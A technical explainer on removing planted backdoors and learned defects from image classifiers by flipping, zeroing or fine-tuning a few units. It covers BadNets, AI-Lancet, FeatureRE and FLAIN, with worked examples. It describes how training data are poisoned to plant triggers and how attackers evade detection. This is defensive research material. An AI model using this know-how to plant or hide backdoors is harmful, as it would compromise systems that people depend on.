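# Repairing a backdoored or defective neural network by flipping or fine-tuning a few units

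## Units, faults and the arithmetic of flipping, zeroing and fine-tuning

Neuron-level repair corrects a trained neural network by changing a few of its internal units and leaving the other weights alone. It is meant for people whose network mostly works but gives wrong outputs under some condition, and who cannot practically retrain it from scratch. The wrong outputs may come from an attacker, who has hidden a behaviour in the network that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, or from an error the network learned in ordinary training.

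*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) examines eight methods of this kind and divides their work into two steps: localisation, which picks out the units that cause the error, and a search for better weights for those units. One way to do the second step is flipping, which reverses the sign of a unit's values so that the unit lowers the output it used to raise. Another is unit fine-tuning, which retrains the located units on extra samples while every other weight stays fixed. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes both as repair methods of AI-Lancet, a system from 2021, and notes that flipping needs no training data. Zeroing, also called pruning, is similar to flipping but sets a unit's contribution to zero, and researchers have measured it far more often.

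### What a unit computes

An image classifier passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the outputs x of the layer before it, multiplies each by an incoming weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

u = v·x + b

Here v stands for the list of incoming weights and v·x for the weighted sum. The unit then applies an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero:

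a = max(0, u)

The result a is the unit's activation. The unit fires when a is above zero and is silent when a is zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a group of neurons called a channel applies the same weights at different places in the image. Repairs usually treat each channel as one unit.

After the last hidden layer, the network computes one score per class. A unit with activation a adds w × a to each class's score, where w is the unit's outgoing weight to that class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Ding, Yang and Huang (2024), in *FLAIN*, write the score calculation as a matrix multiplied by the activations. Each column of the matrix holds one unit's outgoing weights, so changing a column changes only that unit's effect on the class scores.

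### Planted backdoors and inherent defects

A planted backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker adds to a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The standard way to plant one is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first did this with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The poisoned network misread more than 99% of triggered digits as intended. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned network, so a buyer who tested it only on clean images would not have detected the backdoor.

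Their second case was a detector for American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. The three poisoned networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the unpoisoned network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. Despite the similar averages, the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the unpoisoned network. Gu and his co-authors also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

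Ding and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a single quantity for training to minimise:

average loss on clean data + λ × average loss on poisoned data

The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and λ sets how much the poisoned data count. The sum helps to explain why a backdoor can end up in a few units of its own. A unit that fires only on the trigger lowers the second term without changing the first, so neither term penalises it. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer that fired if and only if the trigger was present. Such dormant units, almost silent on normal inputs, are the easiest target for a repair, though an attacker can take steps to avoid creating them. Besides poisoning the data, an attacker can train a small sub-network separately and then splice it into a clean network, as Xiao,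 Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *BDefects4NN*.

An inherent defect is a systematic error that the network acquired in ordinary training. A classifier might mistake huskies photographed on snow for wolves because most of the wolves in its training set stood on snow. (Xiao and colleagues use "common defects" to mean programming mistakes, such as wrongly shaped arrays, which changing a unit cannot fix.) For repair, the important difference from a backdoor is that the network learned to associate snow with wolves from the same correctly labelled photographs that taught it to recognise wolves, and the association lowered the loss on them. Nothing in training favoured keeping that association in a separate unit, and the unit that responds to snow may well help the network to recognise real wolves.

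### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A repair has to remove the fault and keep the rest of the network working, so it takes two numbers to judge one. Clean accuracy is the share of normal, trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Xiao and colleagues define both as probabilities:

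clean accuracy = P(F(x) = y), over clean test inputs x with true labels y

attack success rate = P(F(x′) = y′), over triggered test inputs x′ with the attacker's labels y′

F(x) is the network's answer to the input x. A repair is scored by how far it lowers the attack success rate, where a large drop is better, and clean accuracy, where a small drop is better.

When an attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the attack's success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. One of the traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly and 1.3% of triggered ones, a success rate of 98.5%. The same formula gives about 9% for the unpoisoned network, whose accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the yellow square was on the sign, because a sticker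 makes a sign harder to read. A repaired network that still shows a success rate of a few per cent may therefore have no backdoor left.

Attack success rate doesn't apply to an inherent defect, which has no trigger and no label chosen by an attacker. The natural substitute is the share of affected inputs, such as huskies on snow, that the network still gets wrong after the repair.

### How each repair changes a score

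A unit with activation a and outgoing weight w to one class contributes wa to that class's score. Zeroing replaces wa with 0, so the score changes by −wa. Flipping the sign of w replaces wa with −wa, so the score changes by −2wa.

Flipping a weight therefore changes the class score by exactly twice as much as zeroing it, on every input. If the unit also has a negative weight to another class, flipping makes that weight positive and raises that class's score, again by twice as much as zeroing would. The network's answer depends on the gap between the two scores, and both changes shift that gap in the second class's favor.

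The formulas are exact for units in the last hidden layer. Earlier units affect the output through later layers, so their effect has to be measured or estimated. Xiao and colleagues define a unit's contribution as the size of the change in the output when its activation is set to zero. They approximate this by multiplying the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Under the same approximation, a flip has twice the effect of zeroing. The estimate is less reliable for a flip because the larger change in activation is more likely to switch later ReLU units on or off.

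Fine-tuning has no fixed effect of this kind. It moves the weights of the located units downhill on a loss, a little at a time. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope for an outgoing weight on one sample is

(p − y) × a

where p is the probability the network gives to the class and y is 1 if that is the sample's true class and 0 if not. The slope for the incoming weights depends on whether the unit fires. If u is above zero, the error signal passes back through the unit and is multiplied by the inputs x. If u is below zero, the slope is zero, because a small change in u leaves the activation at zero.

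If a unit stays silent on every sample used for fine-tuning, its incoming and outgoing weights therefore receive no gradient. The same effect occurs in ordinary training. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) concerns units that are silent on almost all training patterns, and points out that the patterns on which a unit is silent do not change its weights. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines an inactive unit as one that outputs zero on the whole training set, and observes that the missing gradient makes it hard for the unit to recover. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean inputs leaves the backdoor units unchanged, since gradient descent updates only units that at least one input activates.

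### A worked example

Suppose a backdoor unit has an outgoing weight of 2 to the class "speed limit" and 0 to every other class. Its activation is 5 on triggered inputs and 0.1 on normal ones. Suppose also that a unit behind an inherent defect has an outgoing weight of 2 to the class "wolf" and an activation of 3 on both faulty and normal inputs. The score changes are as follows.

| Unit and input | Activation | Contribution to the score | Change from zeroing | Change from flipping the outgoing weight |
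|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor unit, triggered input | 5 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Backdoor unit, normal input | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Defect unit, faulty input | 3 | 6 | −6 | −12 |
| Defect unit, normal input | 3 | 6 | −6 | −12 |

Suppose a stop sign carries the trigger, and the rest of the network gives "stop" a score of 8 and "speed limit" a score of 1. The backdoor unit adds 10 to the "speed limit" score, raising it to 11, so the network misreads the sign. Zeroing the unit returns the "speed limit" score to 1 and flipping the unit lowers it to −9, so either change gives "stop" the higher score again.

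Flipping's larger effect matters when localisation has missed a backdoor unit. Suppose a second, undetected unit adds another 9 to the score for "speed limit", for a total of 20. Zeroing the first unit lowers that score to 10, which is still above the correct class's 8, so the network still misreads the sign. If the first unit is flipped instead, the score falls to 0 and the network reads the sign correctly, even though the second unit is still in place.

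On normal inputs the flip does little harm. It lowers the score for "speed limit", the attacker's target class, by 0.4, so the only clean images it could cause the network to misclassify are real speed-limit signs whose score led the next class by less than 0.4. For every other sign, it lowers the score of a wrong answer.

The defect unit behaves differently. The network misclassifies a husky on snow, with 9 for "wolf" and 7 for "husky", but correctly classifies a real wolf on snow, with 11 for "wolf" and 7 for "husky". Zeroing the unit corrects the husky result (3 against 7) but makes the network misclassify the wolf (5 against 7). Flipping it lowers the wolf's score further, to −1 against 7. When the unit fires at 3, a wolf picture stays correctly classified after zeroing only if "wolf" originally led by more than 6 points, and after flipping only if it led by more than 12.

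The damage a repair does to normal outputs, relative to how much it corrects faulty ones, depends on the ratio of the unit's activation on normal inputs to its activation on faulty inputs. This ratio is 0.1 to 5, or one fiftieth, for the backdoor unit and one to one for the defect unit. The outgoing weight cancels out of the ratio, as does the factor of two between flipping and zeroing. Flipping a unit instead of zeroing it therefore doubles both the correction and the damage, and never improves the ratio between them.

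Any outgoing weight between about 0.67 and 1.33 classifies both the wolf and the husky pictures correctly. At a weight of 1, for instance, the husky picture scores 6 for "wolf" against 7 for "husky", and the wolf picture scores 8 against 7. Flipping or zeroing the current weight of 2 cannot produce a value in that range, but fine-tuning can, provided the samples include both kinds of picture. Fine-tuning can also adjust the incoming weights so that the unit fires less on huskies than on wolves. The gradient is large enough to work with. If those are the only two classes, the network at its current weight gives the husky picture an 88% probability of "wolf", and the slope for the outgoing weight is 0.88 × 3, or about 2.6.

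Fine-tuning on clean samples changes the backdoor unit's weights very slowly. Take a clean stop sign to which the network gives a 1% probability of "speed limit". The slope for the unit's outgoing weight is the error times the activation, 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one step moves the weight from 2 to 1.99999. A triggered stop sign with its correct label, to which the network gives a 99% probability of "speed limit", has a slope of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, nearly five thousand times as large. The slope for the incoming weights does not shrink with the activation as long as the unit fires, but the error signal is weak there too because the network already gets the clean sign right. If the unit fires now and then on clean samples, many steps of fine-tuning on them may still weaken it.

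### Flipping the incoming side

So far, flipping a unit has meant changing the sign of its outgoing weight. Changing the signs of its incoming weights and bias instead has a different effect on a ReLU unit. The unit's output changes from max(0, u) to max(0, −u), so it outputs zero where it used to fire and fires where u is negative. The score changes by exactly −wu, whatever the sign of u.

On the triggered stop sign, where u is 5, an incoming flip lowers the "speed limit" score by 10, the same as zeroing and half as much as an outgoing flip. But it can cause errors on normal inputs. If u is −3 on a clean stop sign, the unit outputs 0 before the flip and 3 after it, which adds 6 to "speed limit". If the sign had scored 8 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", it now scores 8 and 9, and the network misclassifies it. An outgoing flip would not have changed the scores on that image, because it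 leaves the unit's output at 0.

The unit's activations don't reveal this problem, because ReLU outputs zero whether u is −0.01 or −30. A low average activation can also hide it. For example, a unit with an average of 0.1 may output 5 on one normal input in fifty and have a negative u on the other forty-nine. The incoming flip would then activate the unit on 98% of normal inputs. With an activation function that is symmetric about zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the incoming and outgoing flips would have the same effect, since reversing the input reverses the output. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so only a change on the outgoing side can make the unit lower the score of its old class.

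Jin and colleagues describe AI-Lancet's flip as reversing the sign of values, which could apply to a unit's incoming or outgoing weights. Ding and colleagues work on the outgoing weights and reverse only the change that training made to them. If training moved a weight from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5, their method sets it to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. This lowers the score on the triggered sign by 15, whereas flipping the weight to −2 would lower it by 20. The two methods give the same result only for a weight that started at zero.

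### What each repair requires

Localisation usually starts from failing samples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong. For an inherent defect, these are easy to collect because they turn up in normal use. For a backdoor, they are inputs that contain the trigger, and the network's owner may have none. Some methods therefore use only clean inputs to find suspect units. Liu and colleagues rank units by their average activation on clean inputs, assuming that the least active units are the most likely to serve a backdoor.

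Once the units are known, flipping or zeroing them requires only access to the weights, with no samples, labels or training. An owner will still want some clean, labelled samples to check that accuracy has held up, especially when it is unclear how many units to change.

Fine-tuning requires correctly labelled samples and the computing power to run gradients back through the network. The number of samples can be small. Xiao and colleagues allowed their repairs 5% of the clean training data. I-REPAIR, one of the eight methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, is designed for owners who have only a limited number of samples and no access to the training set. The choice of samples matters as much as their number. Clean samples protect normal behaviour, but they correct a unit only to the extent that it fires on them. To correct a backdoor unit that never fires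 on clean samples, the owner needs triggered inputs with their true labels, or a good imitation of the trigger.

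## AI-Lancet (2021): locating error-inducing neurons, then flipping or fine-tuning them

AI-Lancet starts from an image the network gets wrong and traces the error to the units responsible. It proposes two ways to correct those units, flipping them or fine-tuning them. Zhao, Zhu, Chen and Zhang presented it in 2021 at CCS, a computer security conference. They tested it on backdoors and general defects, using five datasets and seven network architectures. Jin and colleagues summarise the method in their survey but don't report its results.

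### Finding the units

The localisation procedure has five steps:

1. Find the region of the misclassified image that produces the wrong answer.
2. Remove that region to make a companion image, which is otherwise the same.
3. Run both images through the network and compare their features, meaning the activations inside it.
4. Score each unit by how much it contributes to the difference.
5. Switch off units progressively until the set that causes the error is found.

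The companion image cancels out everything the two pictures share. For example, a stop sign has a red octagon, white letters and a post with or without a yellow sticker, so the units that respond to those features activate about equally in both images. Researchers who have both clean and poisoned data can measure the difference in a unit's activation directly, and call it the trigger-activated change. AI-Lancet approximates it from a single bad image.

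Suppose four units in the last hidden layer determine whether the network outputs "speed limit" or "stop". The weight in the table is a unit's outgoing weight to "speed limit" minus its outgoing weight to "stop", so a positive number favours "speed limit". The last column multiplies this weight by the change in activation, which is a simple way to do the scoring in step 4.

| Unit | Activation with the sticker | Activation with the sticker removed | Weight | Contribution to the difference |
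|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

With the sticker on the sign, the units' contributions add up to 6 + 5 + 4 − 8 = 7, so "speed limit" leads by 7 points. Without the sticker, they add up to 3.5 − 8 = −4.5, so "stop" leads. Searching only for high activations on the bad image would pick C and D, which are part of the network's normal processing. Comparing the images with and without the sticker ranks A and B highest.

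Switching off A leaves "speed limit" ahead by 1 point. Switching off B as well puts "stop" ahead by 4, so the search ends there. Checking the output after each change matters more in earlier layers, where a unit's score only estimates its effect on the output. It also keeps the set small. But a set that corrects one image may be too small for another. If a third backdoor unit were inactive on this stop sign, the search would miss it, so it is safer to repeat the procedure on several failing images.

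Every later step depends on localisation, which is hard to do well. The units picked by the six other criteria that Xiao and colleagues tested had an average overlap of only 17.64% with the units known to be faulty.

Cutting out the region can introduce errors. The black rectangle left where the sticker used to be is also an unusual pattern, so any unit that reacts to black rectangles will show up in the comparison. The cut can also remove part of the object. Februus, another defence that Jin and colleagues describe, also removes the key region of an image, but it does this to filter incoming images while the network is in use. AI-Lancet makes the cut only to find the units, and once it has repaired them, the network can process images without this filtering.

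### The two repairs

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, took the flip from AI-Lancet and wrote their own version as a formula, in which the reversed value is the unit's activation:

Flip(aᵢ) = −aᵢ if unit i is in the located set, and aᵢ otherwise

This has the same effect as reversing all of the unit's outgoing weights, so it avoids the problem that flipping on the incoming side causes with ReLU units. In the example, flipping A and B changes their combined contribution from 11 to −11, and "stop" then leads by 15 points, compared with 4 after zeroing.

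The most useful extra sample for fine-tuning units to remove a backdoor is the failing image with its true label. The companion image is much less useful because A and B don't activate on it and the network already classifies it correctly.

Mistakes in localisation also affect the two repairs differently. If the search wrongly includes a unit that helps classify normal images, flipping reverses that unit completely, regardless of the harm to normal accuracy. Fine-tuning would change it only as much as fitting the samples requires, and might hardly change it if the samples include enough normal images. Flipping can sometimes compensate for a backdoor unit that the search missed, as in the earlier stop-sign example. Fine-tuning can too, but only for triggers that resemble those in the samples.

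In practice, the two repairs in AI-Lancet differ in the data they need, not in whether they are meant for backdoors or general defects. Even flipping needs some data, because AI-Lancet uses a misclassified image to locate the units, and the owner of a backdoored network may not have one.

### Triggers that fill the whole image

AI-Lancet's first two steps assume that the cause of the error sits in one part of the image. This is true of a sticker. It can be written as

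x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

where x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. Removing the pixels where m is 1 removes the trigger and nothing else.

Many later attacks don't fit this description. A filter attack changes the colours of the whole image. WaNet (2021) bends the image slightly, so the trigger is a distortion with no pixels of its own. An input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. With a colour filter or a distortion, cutting out a small region leaves most of the trigger in place, so the network still gives the attacker's answer, and cutting out a large region also removes the object.

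The four units in the table show what can go wrong. Suppose that the trigger is now a colour filter, with the same activations on the bad image, and that the cut removes the whole sign but only half of the filtered area. A falls from 3 to 1.5 and B from 2.5 to 1.25, so they score 3 and 2.5. C and D, which respond to the sign itself, both fall from 4 to 0. C now ranks first with a score of 4, while D scores −8 because it favours "stop". Switching off C and then A corrects the image (7 − 4 − 6 = −3), so the search would return one normal unit and one backdoor unit and leave out B. Flipping C would then harm the network's recognition of real speed-limit signs. The companion image is still classified as "speed limit", by 5.5 points, which would warn a careful owner to reject the pair of images, but the owner would then not have located the backdoor units.

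An inherent defect can raise the same difficulty. Snow may cover most of a picture of a husky, but it can still be cut away from around the dog. If a network fails on dark or blurred photographs, however, the search has no region to remove.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the assumption of a fixed pattern matters in a related task, detecting backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. They trained 20 backdoored networks for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. K-Arm, which searches for a fixed pattern, detected all 20 networks with patch triggers, but only 9 with warping triggers, 2 with input-aware triggers and none with colour filters. K-Arm does not cut images the way AI-Lancet does, so these figures don't measure AI-Lancet's performance, but they show how badly a search for a local pattern can do when the trigger is not local.

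### Flipping without a region to cut

Wang and colleagues kept the flipping step but replaced the method for locating neurons. Their system, FeatureRE, looks for the backdoor in the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of in the pixels. They reason that a trigger must set some group of activations to values that produce the attacker's class, whatever else the image contains. If so, those activations should be nearly the same on every triggered image, even when the triggers look different.

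AI-Lancet picked out the 3% of units that mattered most to the backdoor in six kinds of backdoored network and plotted their activations. Most triggered images had similar values on those units, while clean images did not. These triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of all possible activations defined by fixing the values of the backdoor units and letting the others vary.

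FeatureRE searches for that surface using clean images only. It splits the network into a front part, which turns an image into activations a, and a back part B, which turns activations into an answer. It then trains two things together: a small image-to-image network that imitates the trigger, and a mask m over the activations. The quantity to minimise is

loss( B( (1 − m) · a + m · t ), target class )

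Here t is the average of the masked activations over images that carry the imitation trigger. The formula takes the activations of a clean image, overwrites the masked ones with t, and measures how far the back part is from giving the target class. To avoid useless solutions, the search requires the altered image to stay close to the original and the masked activations to be nearly constant across altered images, and by default it limits the mask to 5% of the activations. The search runs over pairs of source and target classes. If the overwritten activations produce the target class more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor, and the repair flips all the masked activations.

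This required ten clean, labelled images per class (100 for CIFAR-10) and no example of the trigger. With fewer than ten per class, detection became much less accurate. The table shows the results of the flip on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
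|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, warping | 94.52% | 0.63% | 99.22% | 99.20% |
| GTSRB, warping | 99.70% | 0.00% | 99.02% | 98.42% |
| CIFAR-10, colour filter | 98.98% | 0.29% | 91.30% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 98.17% | 0.04% | 91.84% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 92.44% | 0.38% | 91.62% | 91.43% |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points, with the largest loss, 0.6 points, on the traffic signs. Small losses are expected, because flipping units that contribute little on normal inputs changes the output little. The results are good evidence that flipping can remove a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy once the right units are known, even when the trigger covers the whole image. They are weaker evidence on whether the sign had to be reversed, since the comparison does not include zeroing the same units.

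Wang and colleagues compared the flip with two methods that retrain the network, giving each the same ten images per class. NAD, which trains the backdoored network to imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned on clean images, left an average attack success rate of 40.14% and reduced clean accuracy by 17.5 points. I-BAU, which trains the network to resist simulated triggers, did better, with an average attack success rate of 7.29% and a 4.9-point loss of clean accuracy. Both methods differ from AI-Lancet's fine-tuning, which changes only the located units. With so few images, though, leaving most of the network unchanged was clearly an advantage.

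The flip can only help if the search has found the backdoor. FeatureRE missed 2 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with warping triggers. The table's average attack success rate of 0.04% can't include an unrepaired network, because even one among 20 would have raised it by about 5 percentage points. If only the 18 networks that FeatureRE detected were repaired, the average across all 20 would be nearly 10%.

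An attacker who knows about the method can also make the search harder. Wang and colleagues trained backdoored networks with an extra loss term that pushes the backdoor's activations to mix with the normal ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But the attack success rate also fell, from 99.98% to 93.67%, and clean accuracy was 87.36%, against 94.34% for an ordinary patch backdoor. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice that seven-point gap.

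Detection accuracy also depends on which layer is searched. In the same type of network, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% at the last. They attribute the difference to later layers tending to separate different features. A backdoor that shares units with normal processing in early layers may therefore have its own units near the output, where flipping them would do less damage.

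*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) takes a different view of triggers that fill the image and treats them separately from compact ones. For a compact trigger, it searches for the smallest region that still changes the prediction, then makes the network unlearn that pattern. It tries this on each class the attacker might have targeted and keeps the edit that makes the attack success rate collapse, since an edit aimed at the wrong class leaves that rate unchanged. For a whole-image trigger, it briefly trains the network on new clean images without reconstructing the trigger. The stated reason is that such a trigger has no compact part to remove and relies heavily on features that clean images already use.

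If that is right, clean samples are most useful against the same triggers that defeat AI-Lancet's first step. The units that a colour filter shares with ordinary pictures fire on clean images, so training on those images can correct them, whereas dormant units do not fire. NAD's results suggest that the amount of data matters a good deal. After retraining on ten clean images per class, the warping trigger still worked 27.52% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62.76% on the traffic signs. *LoRA as Oracle* also reports one exception, a stealthy full-image trigger designed to resist removal, where clean training did not converge on a repaired network.

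## FLAIN (2024): flipping weight updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared network without sharing their data. Each client trains its own copy on its own data and sends the weight changes, called updates, to a server, which merges them into the shared network. Because the server never receives the data, a malicious client can train its copy on triggered images and send back an update that carries a backdoor.

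FLAIN is a repair that the server makes after training. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Flipping Weight Updates*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2024) reverse the sign of the updates that training made to certain weights. They also compare flipping with zeroing, a comparison that the FeatureRE tests did not include.

### How the server repairs the network

FLAIN works on the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. A unit here is a single input to that layer, which comes from one channel at one position in the image, together with its outgoing weights. Before training begins, the server stores the layer's starting weights, w₀. After training the weights are w₀ + Δw, where Δw is the total change over all rounds. The server then takes these steps:

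1. Run a small set of clean images, the auxiliary dataset, through the network, and record the accuracy and each unit's average activation.
2. Set a threshold just above the lowest average.
3. For every unit at or below the threshold, replace the outgoing weights w₀ + Δw with w₀ − Δw.
4. Measure the accuracy again. If the loss is below a set tolerance, raise the threshold by a small step and go back to step 3.
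5. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, rescale the layer's weights to their original overall size and stop.

Ding and colleagues used a step of 0.0001 and a tolerance of at most 3.5 percentage points for the drop in clean accuracy. The server has no triggered images, so it can't test whether the backdoor is gone, and it keeps flipping until the drop reaches the tolerance. The loop returns the first network that reaches it, so the final drop can exceed 3.5 points. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.1%.

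Quiet units are a sensible target because training on clean images hardly changes their outgoing weights. Most of a quiet unit's Δw must come from images that activate it, and in a poisoned network those are mainly the triggered ones. Flipping Δw therefore mostly reverses the attacker's training. If no client's images activated the unit, Δw is close to zero and the flip barely changes the weights. The reasoning is weaker for a unit that fires strongly on a few clean images, because its average activation can be low even though honest clients trained it.

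### A small example

Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify airplane images containing a trigger as dogs. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the layer feeds directly into the class scores. Each weight in the table is a unit's outgoing weight to "dog" minus its outgoing weight to "airplane".

| Unit | Average activation on clean images | Starting weight w₀ | Change in training Δw | Weight after training | Weight after FLAIN's flip |
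|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| Q | 0.03 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −2.1 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

A triggered airplane activates the units at 4, 3, 2 and 3. Their contributions add up to 6 + 5.1 − 1.4 − 3 = 6.7, so "dog" leads by 6.7 points. The first threshold, 0.0101, selects only P. Flipping P's update changes its contribution from 6 to −5.2, so "airplane" leads by 4.5. Zeroing P would have left "dog" ahead by 0.7.

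The server can't detect that this image is now classified correctly. Clean accuracy hasn't changed, so the server keeps raising the threshold and flips Q 199 steps later. After another 3,700 steps it flips R, which helps the network recognise airplanes. On a clean airplane image that activates R at 3 and S at 1.5 and leaves P and Q inactive, "airplane" led by 3.6 points before R was flipped, and "dog" leads by 1.2 afterward. If the auxiliary dataset contains enough airplanes like this one, the loss exceeds the tolerance and the search stops with R still flipped. Returning the network from one step earlier would have kept the repair of P and Q without flipping R.

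### Reversing an update and reversing a weight

FLAIN reverses only the update, which changes a unit's contribution by −2Δw·a. Zeroing the weight changes it by −(w₀ + Δw)a, and an ordinary flip by twice that. How FLAIN compares with the other two therefore depends on the starting weight. Q started below zero, so FLAIN moves it to −2.1, further than the −1.7 that an ordinary flip would give. A weight that started at 1 and rose by 0.6 would end at 0.4 under FLAIN and still favour "dog", so zeroing would have a larger effect. For a positive weight, FLAIN has a larger effect than zeroing only if training added more than the weight's starting value. In a freshly initialised network the starting weights are usually small, so most of any large weight comes from training, and FLAIN and an ordinary flip give nearly the same result.

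The method needs w₀. The server has it because it initialized the network, but the buyer of a finished network usually doesn't, and can only flip or zero the weights themselves. Someone who owns a fine-tuned version of a public network could use the public weights as w₀, but Δw would then cover only the fine-tuning, and a backdoor already in the public network would remain in w₀.

### Flipping and zeroing in the same layer

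Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-10. In the main tests, four of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data. In each attack, they tried to make the network classify triggered images of class 0 as class 5, 6 or 7, which in CIFAR-10 means classifying airplanes as dogs, frogs or horses. For comparison, the researchers zeroed low-activation units in the same layer. The CIFAR-10 results with data spread evenly among the clients were as follows.

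| Attacker's class | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, zeroing | Attack success, FLAIN | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, zeroing | Clean accuracy, FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 97.3% | 84.1% | 0.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Frog | 97.4% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Horse | 97.1% | 65.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 81.2% | 82.8% |

On MNIST and EMNIST, zeroing brought attack success down to 0.3% or less, so FLAIN had little room to improve. Against one MNIST attack, FLAIN reduced accuracy by half a percentage point more than zeroing did. On FashionMNIST, zeroing worked against two of the attacks but left the third with a 54.4% success rate, compared with 0.6% under FLAIN.

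The gap widened when the clients held different mixes of classes and each attacker planted one piece of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, attack success was then between 79% and 92% after zeroing and less than 2% after FLAIN, though FLAIN lowered clean accuracy by up to nearly 5 points.

This is the most direct evidence that flipping can succeed where zeroing fails, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sign. Ding and colleagues say that both repairs worked on the same layer, but not that they changed the same units. In the horse attack, zeroing lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and FLAIN lowered it by 2.6. Flipping a given set of units should normally disturb clean images at least as much as zeroing them, so the two repairs probably changed different sets. Flipping and zeroing the same units would show how much of FLAIN's advantage comes from reversing the sign. Some of it plausibly does, since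 flipping a unit can offset backdoor units that the threshold missed, as flipping P offset Q in the example.

A low attack success rate also does not mean that the network labels triggered images correctly. If the network labels a triggered airplane a "ship" after the flip, the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Ding and colleagues did not measure how many triggered images the network labeled correctly after the flip.

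In further tests with 20 clients, the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, FLAIN kept attack success near zero at every share, while zeroing became less effective as the share grew. FLAIN worked less well against lightly poisoned data than against heavily poisoned data. When attackers poisoned 20% of their samples, attack success after FLAIN was 3.1% and accuracy fell by the 5 points mentioned earlier. When they poisoned 60%, attack success was 1.0% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. An auxiliary dataset with 20 images per class worked almost as well as one with 80.

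### Reversing updates during training

Ding and colleagues took the idea of reversal from RLR ("robust learning rate"), an earlier defence that acts in every round of training. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, have the server count, for each weight, how many client updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference is smaller than a threshold, the server applies the average update with its sign reversed. For example, with a threshold of 8, a weight that 22 updates would raise and 18 would lower moves against the average, because the difference is only 4. The rationale is that honest clients mostly agree, so disagreement suggests that an attacker is trying to move the weight in a different direction.

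With 4 malicious clients out of 40, RLR reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of an unattacked network. Clean accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%. The defence also slows training, but Ozdayi and colleagues found that the server can switch it on when the network has nearly finished learning and still remove a backdoor.

The threshold is hard to set when there are many attackers. Ozdayi and colleagues place it between the number of malicious clients plus one and the number of honest clients. With 4 malicious clients out of 10, the threshold must be 5 or 6. If all six honest clients agree on the direction of a weight's update and the four attackers oppose them, the difference is 2, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the honest majority's update. In the FLAIN experiments, which also had 40% malicious clients, RLR still removed the backdoor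 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with evenly spread data, attack success rates remained between 64% and 97%.

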